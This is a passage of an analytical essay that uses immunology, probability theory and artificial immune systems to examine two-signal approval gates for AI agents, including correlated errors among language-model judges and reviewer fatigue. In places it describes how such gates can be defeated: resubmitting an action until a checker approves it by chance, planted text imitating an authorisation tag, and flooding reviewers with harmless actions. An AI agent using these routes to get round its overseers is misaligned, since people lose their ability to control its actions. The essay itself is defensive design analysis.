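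When treatment stopped, the signs of red cell destruction approached their original levels within nine weeks, and six patients needed transfusions in that time. Mistaken tagging therefore lowered these patients' haemoglobin by around 2 grams per decilitre, roughly a fifth of their level on the drug. The trial admitted only people with haemoglobin at or below 10 grams per decilitre, so milder cases would lose less. Sanofi, which owned the rights to sutimlimab at the time, paid for the trial.

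Preventing the tag can also cause harm. Bartolmäs and colleagues describe two patients whose skin turned blue over wide areas during treatment with sutimlimab. One also had a severe episode of red cell destruction. When the researchers added the drug to serum from six patients, the antibodies clumped red cells at dilutions 4 to 512 times greater than before. C3d on the cells had been limiting the clumping. Two cases are too few to show how often this harms patients.

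### PNH: tagged cells that survive long enough to be eaten

In paroxysmal nocturnal haemoglobinuria (PNH), a mutation in blood-forming cells leaves some red cells without CD55 and CD59, two of the proteins that shield healthy cells from complement. Without treatment, complement bursts these red cells in the bloodstream. The drug eculizumab stops this by blocking C5, which complement needs for its final, cell-bursting steps.

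Eculizumab blocks complement at a step after C3, so C3 fragments keep collecting on the unprotected cells. *Eculizumab treatment* explains that doctors had not seen such coated cells in PNH before because the cells burst as soon as complement attacked them. With the drug, the cells survive, and macrophages remove some of them, probably through CR3.

According to *Anti-complement Treatment for Paroxysmal Nocturnal Hemoglobinuria*, every patient on eculizumab has C3-coated red cells. *Complement diagnostics and therapeutics for the pediatric population* reports that about 20 to 25% of patients on C5 inhibitors lose enough of these cells for it to matter clinically. The review *Paroxysmal Nocturnal Hemoglobinuria* reports that about 25% still need transfusions, though some of them need transfusions because their bone marrow is failing.

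Blocking complement earlier, at C3, can help patients who are still anaemic on eculizumab. *Normalisation of haemoglobin and control of breakthrough haemolysis* reports a trial in which 35 of 41 such patients needed no transfusions on pegcetacoplan, a C3 blocker, compared with 6 of 39 who stayed on eculizumab. Pegcetacoplan also reduces the bursting of red cells, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to phagocytes.

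Blocking C5 in these patients also removes C5a, the textbook second signal, yet their phagocytes still destroy coated cells. Other signals may activate CR3 instead. Rare, unprompted ingestion may also add up, since a red cell passes through the liver and spleen repeatedly. If the chance of ingestion on one pass is *p*, the chance of surviving *n* independent passes is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* at one in a thousand, about 37% of the cells would survive a thousand passes. An approval gate has a similar weakness if an agent can keep resubmitting a harmful action until a checker approves it by chance.

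Expiry seems to matter here too. *C3 mutations and poor pegcetacoplan response in paroxysmal nocturnal hemoglobinuria* notes that patients respond less well to eculizumab when their red cells carry little CR1. CR1 on red cells helps factor I trim C3b, so a shortage of CR1 could leave the C3b coat recognisable for longer.

### CD47 and the right of veto

Healthy cells also carry a signal that restrains ingestion. CD47, a surface protein on red cells and most other cells, binds a macrophage receptor called SIRP-alpha, which then sends an inhibitory signal into the macrophage.

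Oldenborg, Zheleznyak and colleagues (2000), in *Role of CD47 as a Marker of Self on Red Blood Cells*, transfused red cells from mice without CD47 into normal mice. Macrophages in the spleen rapidly removed these cells, although the researchers had not coated them with opsonin, while normal red cells stayed in circulation. Oldenborg, Gresham and Lindberg (2001) found that CD47 also restrains the ingestion of opsonised red cells, but that strong enough signals from Fc and complement receptors can outweigh it.

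The veto also depends on the phagocyte. Mice born without CD47 generally keep their own red cells, apparently because macrophages that develop without CD47 do not respond to cells that lack it.

Complement binding follows the rule "run if confirmed", at least on resting macrophages, while CD47 follows "run unless vetoed". A missing confirmation leaves a bacterium uneaten, which corresponds to a wrongful block, while a missing veto gets a healthy cell eaten, which corresponds to a wrongful execution. PNH also involves missing vetoes, but at an earlier stage, because the affected cells lack CD55 and CD59, which normally stop complement from building up on them.

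A veto causes little delay when it is attached to the thing it protects. A macrophage meets CD47 as soon as it touches a cell, so it does not have to wait for a possible objection. The software equivalent is a branch that its owner has marked as protected, which the server will not delete whatever permissions the agent has. Giving a user thirty seconds to object to a command is a much weaker veto, because silence may mean consent or that the user has left the room. Vetoes therefore suit permanent protection marks, while judgements about a particular action are safer as confirmations. A gate can use both, but a protection mark should overrule any number of approvals, which CD47 does not do.

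Microbes can exploit a recognised route as well. Smirnov, Daily and colleagues (2023), in *Phagocytosis via complement receptor 3 enables microbes to evade killing by neutrophils*, studied *Neisseria gonorrhoeae*, the bacterium that causes gonorrhoea. A strain without certain surface proteins entered human neutrophils through CR3 and provoked little of the toxic oxygen response that normally helps to kill bacteria. Harmless beads coated with iC3b did not provoke it either, so the weak response is a property of the receptor. Merle and colleagues describe how CR3 normally helps phagocytes to dispose of the body's own dying cells without causing inflammation. Smirnov and colleagues detected no C3 on the bacteria when only neutrophils were present, which suggests that the bacteria engaged the receptor without a complement tag. A gate faces the same danger if planted text can imitate a tag, especially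 for routine actions that nobody logs or reviews. It should check who issued the tag as well as its form.

### What the body can afford to lose

None of these studies measures how often a second signal saves a healthy cell. The researchers chose the coats on the volunteers' red cells, and the patients had diseases in which tagging had already gone wrong. Part of the body's accuracy also comes from the tag itself. In *Efficient complement-mediated clearance of immunosuppressed T cells by macrophages*, serum coated damaged T lymphocytes with complement but not healthy, dividing ones, and macrophages ingested only the damaged cells. *Antibodies to Senescent Antigen and C3 Are Not Required* reports that red cells have a normal lifespan in mice without C3, so complement is not necessary for the routine disposal of old red cells.

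Haemoglobin levels also underestimate the number of mistakes, because they depend on production as well as destruction. An adult's bone marrow makes about two million red cells a second, and *Efficient complement-mediated clearance of immunosuppressed T cells by macrophages* cites an estimate of 100 billion new neutrophils a day. A person can therefore lose many healthy cells to phagocytes every day and have only mild anaemia, or none. Red cells are also interchangeable, so it doesn't matter which ones are lost.

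A company that loses its only copy of a customer database cannot make up for it by keeping a million other files intact, so the error rate a body tolerates is no guide to the rate an approval gate should tolerate. The comparison is closest for actions that are easy to undo, such as deleting a branch that colleagues still have on their own machines. A tag that is occasionally wrong may be acceptable for those actions, but the case for a separate confirmation is much stronger when the agent is about to delete the last copy.

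## Probability theory: what a second signal buys and costs

Simple probability shows how the two kinds of error at an approval gate depend on how accurate the tag and the confirmation are. It also shows how much damage a harmful action must do before a second signal is worth having.

### Counting both errors

Suppose that agents propose *N* actions and that a share *h* of them is harmful or unauthorised ("harmful" for short). Four more rates describe the gate:

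- *t*<sub>h</sub> and *t*<sub>b</sub> are the shares of harmful and benign actions that carry an authorisation tag.
- *c*<sub>h</sub> and *c*<sub>b</sub> are the shares of tagged harmful and tagged benign actions that the confirmer approves.

An action runs only if it has both the tag and the confirmation. There are *N*·*h* harmful actions, of which a share *t*<sub>h</sub> get the tag, and a share *c*<sub>h</sub> of those get the confirmation too:

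wrongful executions = *N* · *h* · *t*<sub>h</sub> · *c*<sub>h</sub>

A benign action runs with probability *t*<sub>b</sub>·*c*<sub>b</sub>, and the gate stops the rest:

wrongful blocks = *N* · (1 − *h*) · (1 − *t*<sub>b</sub> · *c*<sub>b</sub>)

Setting *c*<sub>h</sub> and *c*<sub>b</sub> to 1 gives the results for a gate that relies on the tag alone. Neither rate can exceed 1, so if the tagging stays the same, adding a confirmation can only lower wrongful executions and raise wrongful blocks.

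Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful. The tag wrongly covers 20% of the harmful actions and correctly covers 98% of the benign ones. The confirmer approves 10% of the tagged harmful actions and 99% of the tagged benign ones. These figures are invented, and the 10% approval rate is generous to human reviewers, since participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) approved at least 40% of the overreaching actions that permission prompts showed them.

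With the tag alone, 2 harmful actions run (10 × 0.2) and the gate stops about 200 benign ones (9,990 × 0.02). With both signals, an average of 0.2 harmful actions run, or one in every 50,000 proposed, and the gate stops about 298 benign ones. The second signal prevents an average of 1.8 harmful actions from running and blocks about 98 more benign ones.

Confirmation also takes time. All 9,792 tagged actions need it, and only 2 of them are harmful. At ten seconds each, the confirmations take about 27 hours, or 15 hours for every harmful action prevented. There are about 100 confirmations for every extra block, so confirming takes more time than the extra blocks would waste, unless each wrongful block wastes more than about 17 minutes.

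### When both signals make the same mistake

Multiplying 0.2 by 0.1 assumes that the confirmer is equally likely to approve a harmful action whether or not it has a tag. That is often unrealistic, because the tag and the confirmation may rest on the same misreading of the user's request.

Let *q* be the share of all harmful actions, tagged or not, that the confirmer would approve. If the errors are independent, *c*<sub>h</sub> equals *q*. If not, the share of harmful actions that pass both checks differs from *t*<sub>h</sub>·*q* by an amount called the covariance. As *Comparison of Two Bayesian Methods* sets out for medical tests, dividing the covariance by √(*t*<sub>h</sub>(1 − *t*<sub>h</sub>) · *q*(1 − *q*)) gives the correlation, ρ. Rearranging that definition gives the joint pass rate:

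share passing both = *t*<sub>h</sub> · *q* + ρ · √(*t*<sub>h</sub>(1 − *t*<sub>h</sub>) · *q*(1 − *q*))

In the example, *t*<sub>h</sub> is 0.2 and *q* is 0.1, so the square root is 0.12. With ρ = 0.5, the joint pass rate is 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.08, and wrongful executions rise from 0.2 to 0.8. The confirmer's overall accuracy is unchanged, but it now approves 40% of the harmful actions that reach it, because those are the ones it tends to misjudge.

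The correlation cannot reach 1 here, because the share passing both checks cannot exceed the share passing the stricter one. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou, 2025) gives this limit for tests with any form of dependence. In the example, it caps ρ at about 0.67 and the number of wrongful executions at 1. Even in the worst case, the confirmation halves the number of harmful actions that run, as long as *q* is in fact 0.1.

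A correlation of 0.5 is plausible when AI models supply both signals. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gave nine language models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. Across that range, the example would have between 0.4 and 0.9 wrongful executions. This is only a rough guide, because judging sentences differs from judging an agent's actions.

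Kohli converts the average correlation, ρ, into a number of independent votes with a formula from survey statistics, *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ), where *k* is the number of judges. Nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above 2.6. All nine models agreed on 319 items, and about 9% of those unanimous answers were wrong. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

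*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated between models from the same developer and between models that are individually accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as their capabilities improve. A better model may therefore lower *q* but raise ρ. Using a different type of judge may not help much, because *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of language models and specialised decision models were still correlated.

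Shared errors are also hard to notice while the system is running. If two checks disagree, someone can investigate. But *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that an internally consistent shared error leaves no contradiction to find. A log in which the confirmer nearly always agrees with the tag could come from two good checks or from two checks with the same blind spot.

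In one medical study, a second check found no additional cancers. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, examined patients with bowel symptoms who had taken the same stool test twice. Counting a patient as positive if either result is positive resembles stopping an AI action if either check flags it. The first test detected 9 of 10 cancers. If the errors had been independent, a repeat test of the same accuracy would have raised the detection rate from 90% to 99%. But the second test missed the same cancer as the first, so the rate stayed at 90%.

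However, the repeat test wrongly flagged another 48 of the 1,299 people without cancer. Ten cancers are too few for a precise estimate, but the case shows why we cannot predict the accuracy of the pair from the accuracy of each test alone.

A second signal could also weaken the first, because a user who knows that each action will need confirmation might grant broader permissions. If the confirmer approves 40% of tagged harmful actions, and broader permissions raise *t*<sub>h</sub> from 0.2 to 0.5, wrongful executions return to 2, as with the original tag alone.

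### How costly a harmful action must be

Let *B* be the cost of a wrongful block and *H* the cost of a wrongful execution. Leaving reviewing time aside, the second signal is worth having if the harm it prevents costs more than the extra blocks:

*H* / *B* > [(1 − *h*) · *t*<sub>b</sub> · (1 − *c*<sub>b</sub>)] / [*h* · *t*<sub>h</sub> · (1 − *c*<sub>h</sub>)]

In the example, the second signal prevents 1.8 harmful executions but adds 98 wrongful blocks, so it is worth adding if one harmful execution is worse than about 54 wrongful blocks. If the correlation ρ is 0.5, the second signal prevents only 1.2 harmful executions, and the threshold rises to about 82 wrongful blocks. At the highest possible correlation, the threshold is about 98.

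These figures keep *c*<sub>b</sub> at 0.99, which assumes that the two checks make independent errors about benign actions. If those errors had a correlation of 0.5, many of the confirmer's mistaken refusals would fall on actions that were already blocked for lacking a tag. The second signal would then add only about 28 blocks, and the break-even would drop to about 24. So although correlation is harmful when both checks approve the same bad actions, correlated refusals of good actions reduce the number of blocks that the second check adds.

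The result depends heavily on how common harmful actions are. With independent errors, the break-even would be about 5 wrongful blocks if one action in 100 were harmful instead of one in 1,000, and about 540 if one in 10,000 were. A second signal that is worthwhile for an agent working among untrusted web pages could therefore be wasted on an agent that reformats text files.

Reviewing time raises the break-even much further. Suppose a wrongful block takes up five minutes of a user's time. The 98 extra blocks then take about 8 hours, and the confirmations another 27. Dividing the total by 1.8 gives almost 20 hours of work for each harmful execution prevented, or nearly 30 hours with ρ = 0.5, which is more work than most easily undone mistakes would cause.

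### Two ways to combine two checks

So far, an action has needed approval from both checks to run. A designer could instead let it run if at least one check approves it. The two rules have opposite effects on the errors.

Under the second rule, the gate queries the confirmer only when an action has no tag. The table uses the example's figures and assumes independent errors, so the confirmer approves 10% of harmful actions and 99% of benign ones whether or not they have a tag.

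| Rule | Wrongful executions | Wrongful blocks | Actions to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag alone | 2 | 200 | 0 |
| Run only if both say yes | 0.2 | 298 | 9,792 |
| Block only if both say no | 2.8 | 2 | 208 |

Blocking an action only when the tag is missing and the confirmer rejects it almost eliminates wrongful blocks and takes about 35 minutes of reviewing instead of 27 hours. It also allows 0.8 more wrongful executions than using the tag alone, because the confirmer mistakenly approves some harmful actions that the missing tag would have stopped.

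The word "both" can mislead anyone who borrows results from medicine, because a positive medical test is a finding of danger, not an approval. Böttcher and colleagues analyse an "AND" rule that classes a person as infected only if both tests are positive, which corresponds to blocking an action only if both checks object. Their "OR" rule, under which one positive test is enough, corresponds to running an action only if both checks approve.

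Böttcher and colleagues apply the OR rule, which counts any positive result as positive, to three rapid coronavirus tests. The best of the three detects about 75% of infections in people with symptoms. If the tests' errors were independent, combining them this way would raise detection to 97.5%, with a false positive rate of 1.3%. In nine antibody tests, however, they found that among people who had been infected, a positive result on one test made a positive result on another about 40% more likely on average.

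They also show that accuracy is the same whether the tests happen together or one after the other. At a gate, running both checks at once shortens the wait, while running them in order lets the gate skip the second check whenever the first decides the outcome. When both must approve, the second check can rarely be skipped, because nearly every action has a tag and goes on to the confirmer.

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) study the same choice in organisations where the people who judge projects sometimes reject good ones and accept bad ones. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, any of several units can approve a project, so one unit may accept what another has rejected. The hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects but rejects more good ones. Which arrangement does better depends on the mix of projects and the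 cost of each kind of error.

In the example, the hierarchy, which requires both approvals, has 2.6 fewer wrongful executions than the polyarchy, which requires either one, and about 296 more wrongful blocks. The hierarchy is therefore better if a harmful execution is worse than about 114 wrongful blocks. If a harmful execution is as bad as 54 to 114 wrongful blocks, the hierarchy is better than the tag alone, but the polyarchy is better than both. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) adds the cost of evaluating projects to this trade-off. At the gate, this addition also favours the polyarchy, which needs about one forty-seventh as many reviews.

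Correlated errors can make either rule less effective. If the two checks' errors on benign actions had a correlation of 0.5, blocking only the actions that both checks flag would produce about 72 wrongful blocks instead of 2.

Accepting either approval alone also carries a risk that the error counts leave out, because a confirmation can then replace a missing permission, which only the user can grant. A gate could use different rules for different actions, letting the user approve an untagged file edit but requiring both a tag and a confirmation to delete a server branch.

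### The cost threshold for one action

The rates above describe thousands of actions, but the gate must decide about one at a time. Let *p* be the probability that a particular action is harmful, given everything the gate knows about it. Running the action has an expected cost of *p*·*H*, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)·*B*. Running is cheaper when *p*·*H* < (1 − *p*)·*B*, which rearranges to:

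run only if *p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general form of this rule. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a wrongful execution is 54 times as bad as a wrongful block, the threshold drops to 1 in 55, or about 1.8%, and the gate should block many actions that are very probably fine.

This is the earlier break-even point in another form. When the confirmer refuses a tagged action in the example, the chance that the action is harmful is 1.8 out of 99.7, again about 1.8%. Following the refusal makes sense only if that chance exceeds the threshold. If harmful executions did less damage than this requires, the gate would do better to run the action despite the refusal, and asking for confirmation would be pointless.

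Elkan's card payment example shows why one threshold should not cover every action. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20, because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20 in annoyance. Under these assumptions, the bank should approve a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is below about 15%, but a $10,000 payment only if it is below about 2%. A gate could similarly set a lower limit on the chance of harm for deleting a shared database than for deleting a temporary file.

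*H* and *B* have to be measured from the same baseline. Elkan criticises a well-known loan dataset whose costs imply that refusing a good customer leaves the bank worse off than refusing a bad one, although the bank keeps its money in both cases. For a gate, *H* should be how much worse it is to run a harmful action than to block it, and *B* how much worse it is to block a benign action than to run it.

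### When one better check beats two

Two yes-or-no checks discard information about how close each decision was. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is harmful and the threshold is a 1.8% probability of harm. One checker detects that a command affects a shared server, and another detects that the user's request was vague. Each warning sign is ten times as common among harmful actions as among benign ones, and the two signs occur independently within each group.

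Either sign alone raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to about 1%, which is below the threshold for blocking. If two checkers each see only one of the signs, both approve, and a gate that requires their separate approvals runs the action. Both signs together raise the probability to about 9%, so a single checker that saw both would block the action.

A checker with access to all the evidence can in principle do at least as well as any rule for combining the two verdicts, because it could work out the verdicts and apply the rule itself. In the running example, the pair approves 97% of benign actions and 2% of harmful ones, or 8% of harmful ones when the correlation ρ is 0.5. A single check with a stricter threshold is more accurate than the pair if it approves the same share of harmful actions and more of the benign ones. This is easier when the correlation is higher, because the pair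 then approves more harmful actions. A single check also removes the need for 9,792 separate confirmations.

Kohli's panel illustrates this, although it decided by majority rather than unanimously. On one of the three sets of sentences, the best single model was right 84% of the time and the panel of nine was right 78% of the time. On another set, they were almost equally accurate. Identifying the best model before relying on it alone requires test cases with known answers.

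A stricter threshold also requires accurate probabilities. Elkan notes that one common type of classifier usually ranks cases correctly but gives probabilities too close to 0 or 1, and recommends finding a working threshold by experiment. Harmful actions are rare, which makes such experiments difficult. To show with 95% confidence that a check approves fewer than 2% of harmful actions, a tester needs about 150 harmful cases with no mistaken approvals. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, ordinary use would produce that many only after about 150,000 actions, so the tester would have to construct most of the cases.

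Two checks are stronger than one when no single check can have all the evidence. A program may be able to list the branches on the server, but only the user knows which ones they meant by "old". Two checks also help when an attacker could defeat one with planted text but couldn't reach the other. In both cases, the second check helps because it has different evidence or a different weakness. Fanshawe and colleagues cite work from the 1980s showing that a further test can make a diagnostic sequence worse overall, so the number of checks is a poor measure of safety.

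### Attention as a budget

The formulas treat *c*<sub>h</sub> as fixed, however many actions a person reviews. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, replaces it with a reviewer who tires. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews, ℓ, reaches a capacity, *C*. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%:

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − *C*))

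Turan simulated the reviewers instead of recruiting people, and chose the shape of the fatigue curve without fitting it to human behaviour. Turan also personally labelled the 125 example actions. An AI model and a set of fixed rules scored each action's risk, and the simulated gate sent actions above a chosen score to the reviewer.

| Capacity (reviews) | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that run at that share | Dangerous actions that run if all are reviewed |
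|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the simulation, reviewing everything was always less safe than reviewing about two thirds of the actions. Turan acknowledges that a result of this kind follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The two-thirds figure should not guide a real gate, because Turan labelled 83 of the 125 actions dangerous. The choice of how much to review is very different when one action in 1,000 is harmful.

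The break-even depends heavily on the harmful share *h*, which varies with the person or model deciding what counts as harmful. Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions in three roles. It labelled 45 as safe in the cautious role and 87 in the pragmatic role.

If reviewers follow Turan's curve, confirmation loses most of its benefit in the example of 10,000 actions. A reviewer with a capacity of 50 drops to 20% reliability after 90 reviews and stays there for the rest of the 9,792 reviews. About 1.6 harmful actions would run, compared with 2 for the tag alone. The break-even would rise from 54 wrongful blocks to about 245. This is a pessimistic case because the curve has no term for rest. If capacity recovered fully each night, one reviewer could do the work reliably in 196 days.

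An attacker could exploit the same limit by hiding a malicious action among harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, the reviewer had a capacity of 25. A gate that sent 88% of routine actions for review let the malicious action through 40% of the time with only 50 harmless actions. When the gate sent 26% for review, the attack did not succeed until there were about 100 harmless actions. With enough harmless actions, both gates failed about 80% of the time.

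Reviewing fewer actions helps only if the gate picks the right ones. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 actions are hard to reverse, including all 10 harmful ones. Confirming only those 500 would take 482 reviews and about 80 minutes. It would prevent the same 1.8 wrongful executions and add only 5 wrongful blocks, for a break-even of less than 3. But any harmful action the gate sorted as routine would run on its tag alone. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a simulation with assumed fatigue, and adds that an agent's own account of where a request came from is not a reliable reason to skip approval.

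Even reviewers who never tire can check only a limited number of actions. At ten seconds a review, one person can check 2,880 actions in an eight-hour day. If agents propose 10,000 actions a day and 9,792 need confirmation, three reviewers will have a backlog that grows each day, and even four will have little slack.

Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, study this problem with a mathematical model, without data from real reviewers. In the model, a program either handles a task itself or sends it to a queue of human experts. Each task in the queue delays those behind it, so a review causes more total delay when the backlog is longer. They prove that the best policy reviews fewer borderline tasks as the queue grows and more of them as the program becomes less reliable. Beyond a certain load, no policy can meet the safety standard without the queue growing forever. *Queue &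 AI* (2026), another theoretical model, also accounts for the waiting each review causes, and recommends review only when the risk of error is high enough to justify that wait.

Wang and Rachev's policy lets more tasks through unreviewed when reviewers are busy. That may suit a bank that must answer a customer at once, but at an approval gate a backlog would lead to wrongful executions, and an attacker could create the backlog deliberately. The gate can instead delay actions that are hard to undo. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and, when demand exceeds it, adding delay, pausing low-priority agents or bringing in more reviewers. It also recommends slipping known-bad actions into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch, which would give an organisation its own estimate of *c*<sub>h</sub>.

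## Computer intrusion detectors that copied the immune second signal

The closest engineering precedent for a two-signal gate comes from computer security, and its designers measured its errors. LISYS, short for Lightweight Intrusion Detection System, watches the traffic on a local network for signs of a break-in. *An Immunological Model of Distributed Detection and Its Application to Computer Security* (Hofmeyr, 1999) gives the fullest account of the design. *Architecture for an Artificial Immune System* (Hofmeyr and Forrest) presents LISYS as one application of ARTIS, a general framework for artificial immune systems.

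The intrusion detector LISYS copies a rule for T lymphocytes called costimulation. A T lymphocyte that binds its target responds only if it also receives a second signal, usually a chemical associated with tissue damage, and dies otherwise. This removes lymphocytes that bind to the body's own healthy tissue. Under the complement rule, by contrast, a macrophage that gets no second signal survives and may release the particle.

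### How LISYS raises an alarm

LISYS examines only the start of each connection, which it encodes as a 49-bit string identifying the two computers and the service they are using, such as email or remote login. Hofmeyr assumed that frequent connections are legitimate, so LISYS has to pick out unusual ones without any examples of attacks.

It does this with detectors, which are also strings of 49 bits. A detector matches a connection if the two strings agree in at least 12 consecutive positions. In the main tests, each of 50 computers had 100 detectors. A detector can go through four stages:

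1. LISYS generates the detector at random and compares it with live traffic for a few days. If it matches anything, LISYS deletes it and generates another. The survivors mostly match connections that are new or rare.
2. The detector counts its matches. When the count reaches an activation threshold, normally ten, LISYS sends an alarm to a human operator.
3. The operator has a fixed time, normally one day, to confirm that an attack caused the alarm.
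4. Without confirmation, LISYS deletes the detector as self-reactive and replaces it. With confirmation, the detector can become a memory detector, which LISYS keeps indefinitely and which raises an alarm after a single match.

In the main tests the count faded by about one match a day, so ten matches spread over months would raise no alarm. This suits attacks that come in bursts, but a patient attacker can stay below the threshold. An attack from many addresses at once might also escape, because each detector might match only a few of the connections. LISYS therefore gives each computer a sensitivity level, which rises whenever one of its detectors records a first match. The higher level temporarily lowers the threshold for all the detectors on that computer. In a simulated attack from many addresses, sensitivity levels improved detection by up to ten times.

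If the operator doesn't respond to an alarm, LISYS treats it as false. Hofmeyr rejected the opposite default, under which silence would count as confirmation, because operators would have to respond to every false alarm. It would also let an impostor with the operator's access order the deletion of every detector. But under the chosen default, if the operator is away for more than a day, LISYS deletes detectors whose alarms were correct.

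### What the tests measured

Hofmeyr recorded 50 days of traffic among 50 computers at the University of New Mexico, a total of 2.3 million connections. Removing web servers and other sources that constantly make new connections left 1.5 million. The recordings included seven real incidents, most of which involved probing for weaknesses. In at least one, the intruder got into a computer. The tests simulated all 50 computers on a single machine.

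Hofmeyr reports in his abstract that LISYS detects real intrusions with less than one false alarm per day, but the detections and the false alarm rate come from different experiments. LISYS detected all seven real incidents in a test without operator confirmation, at a setting that produced about eight false alarms a day. The lowest false alarm rate, about one every three days, comes from a later simulation with an artificial attack. LISYS flagged 23% of that attack's connections at first and 74% when the attack was repeated ten days later, after LISYS had formed memory detectors. The better figure to cite is 1.76 false alarms a day, from Hofmeyr and Forrest's test of the full system, which detected all seven real incidents.

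Hofmeyr also tested costimulation separately on seven days of real traffic that contained no attacks. The table shows the number of false alarms per day.

| Matches needed for an alarm | No confirmation required | One day to confirm | About six minutes to confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.3 | 52.0 | 30.0 |
| 10 | 7.8 | 4.3 | 2.6 |

At the normal threshold, confirmation cut false alarms by two-thirds if the operator had six minutes to respond, but by less than half if the operator had a day. The delay matters because a detector can keep raising false alarms until the deadline passes. Confirmation only stops the same detector from raising more after that, so the first false alarm still reaches the operator.

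Requiring ten matches instead of one had a larger effect, cutting false alarms ninefold. In a separate test on the seven incidents, it also reduced the share of attack connections that LISYS flagged from 100% to 81%. Hofmeyr's test could not measure whether requiring confirmation also reduced detection, because the traffic contained no attacks. The test also used a simulated operator, who was assumed to always answer correctly and on time and therefore never confirmed anything.

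An approval gate could borrow the idea of penalising the source of a mistake. If a user refuses an action that a permission rule had tagged as allowed, the gate could suspend the rule as well as stop the action. It should do this only after an explicit refusal. If it treated silence as a refusal, as LISYS does, it would discard sound rules whenever the user was away.

### A later test on a different network

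Glickman, Balthrop and Forrest (2003), in *A Machine Learning Evaluation of an Artificial Immune System*, tested the intrusion detector LISYS on 62 days of traffic from a network with 17 active machines. They carried out five attacks themselves and inserted the recordings into the normal traffic. Over 120 runs, LISYS flagged an average of 61.4% of attack packets and raised 4.1 false alarms a day.

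The system flagged at least part of four of the attacks in 69% to 99% of runs. It detected the fifth, an attack on the firewall, in only one run, probably because that attack consisted of 12 packets and the researchers had raised the activation threshold to 100 matches. They had also adjusted this threshold using the same data they reported results on, so the system could perform worse on new traffic.

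Glickman and colleagues ran a harder test than Hofmeyr and Forrest's because they kept the traffic in its original order. Hofmeyr and Forrest had simulated long periods by drawing normal connections at random from their recordings, which broke up any bursts of unusual but legitimate activity. Glickman and colleagues found that false alarms, like attacks, can come in clusters.

To study costimulation, Glickman and colleagues started with a much simpler program. It recorded every connection in the first 30 days and flagged any others after that, catching 97.7% of attack packets but raising about 102 false alarms a day. They then added a form of confirmation. When an alarm turned out to be false, the program added that connection to its list of normal ones a day later. This reduced false alarms without reducing detection.

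The feedback in this experiment came from the researchers' labels, so it was always correct. A real operator who overlooked an attack would have taught the program to ignore it. Two experiments clearly show the effect of costimulation on false alarms. Glickman and colleagues removed several mechanisms from the full version of LISYS but never removed costimulation alone, so its effect on missed attacks in LISYS is unknown.

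### Signs of damage instead of an operator

Hofmeyr proposed a version of LISYS that would act on its own alarms. If enough computers flagged the same suspicious connection, the target computer would block it immediately, and the block would lapse unless the operator confirmed it. A legitimate user who tried something new might then have to wait half a day. An AI agent could similarly begin with a reversible step, such as moving old branches to an archive, and delete them only after confirmation.

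Hofmeyr also hoped to replace the operator with signs of damage, such as slow responses or a changed system file. But a computer under an attacker's control may not report its own damage, and slow responses would not reveal the theft of confidential data.

Later researchers developed this approach from danger theory, the immunologist Polly Matzinger's proposal that the immune system responds to signs of damage instead of to everything foreign. Dendritic cells are central to the theory. They collect proteins in tissues, sense whether nearby cells are dying from injury or normally, and pass both kinds of information to T lymphocytes.

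Greensmith, Twycross and Aickelin, in *Dendritic Cells for Anomaly Detection*, copied the immune second signal in an algorithm that judges programs by what is happening on the computer while they run. It treats a high rate of outgoing traffic as a sign of danger and a steady rate as a sign of safety. In a small test, one program scanned 1,000 network addresses, as an attacker might, and another later transferred a file. With the most effective settings, the algorithm associated the scan with danger 83% of the time and the file transfer 18% of the time.

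*Detecting Anomalous Process Behaviour using Second Generation Artificial Immune Systems*, by Twycross, Aickelin and Whitbrook, describes a larger test on a file server. The first signal was a type of system call (a program's request to the operating system) not seen during training. The second was a level of memory or file use not seen during training. The team created 40 scenarios of about 50 minutes each, and half included a successful attack.

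| What raises an alarm | Attack scenarios flagged (of 20) | Normal scenarios flagged (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar system call | 18 | 12 |
| Unfamiliar memory or file use | 20 | 20 |
| Both, close together in time | 15 | 3 |

Adding the second signal removed nine of the 12 false alarms but caused the system to miss three more attacks. Memory and file use were unhelpful alone because they reached unfamiliar levels at some point in every scenario. They became useful when the algorithm linked them to system calls made at about the same time, just as a confirmation is more useful when it applies to a single command. The algorithm also discards detectors that match a system call while memory and file use look normal. The team switched off both features together for the comparison, so the test does not measure how much each contributed.

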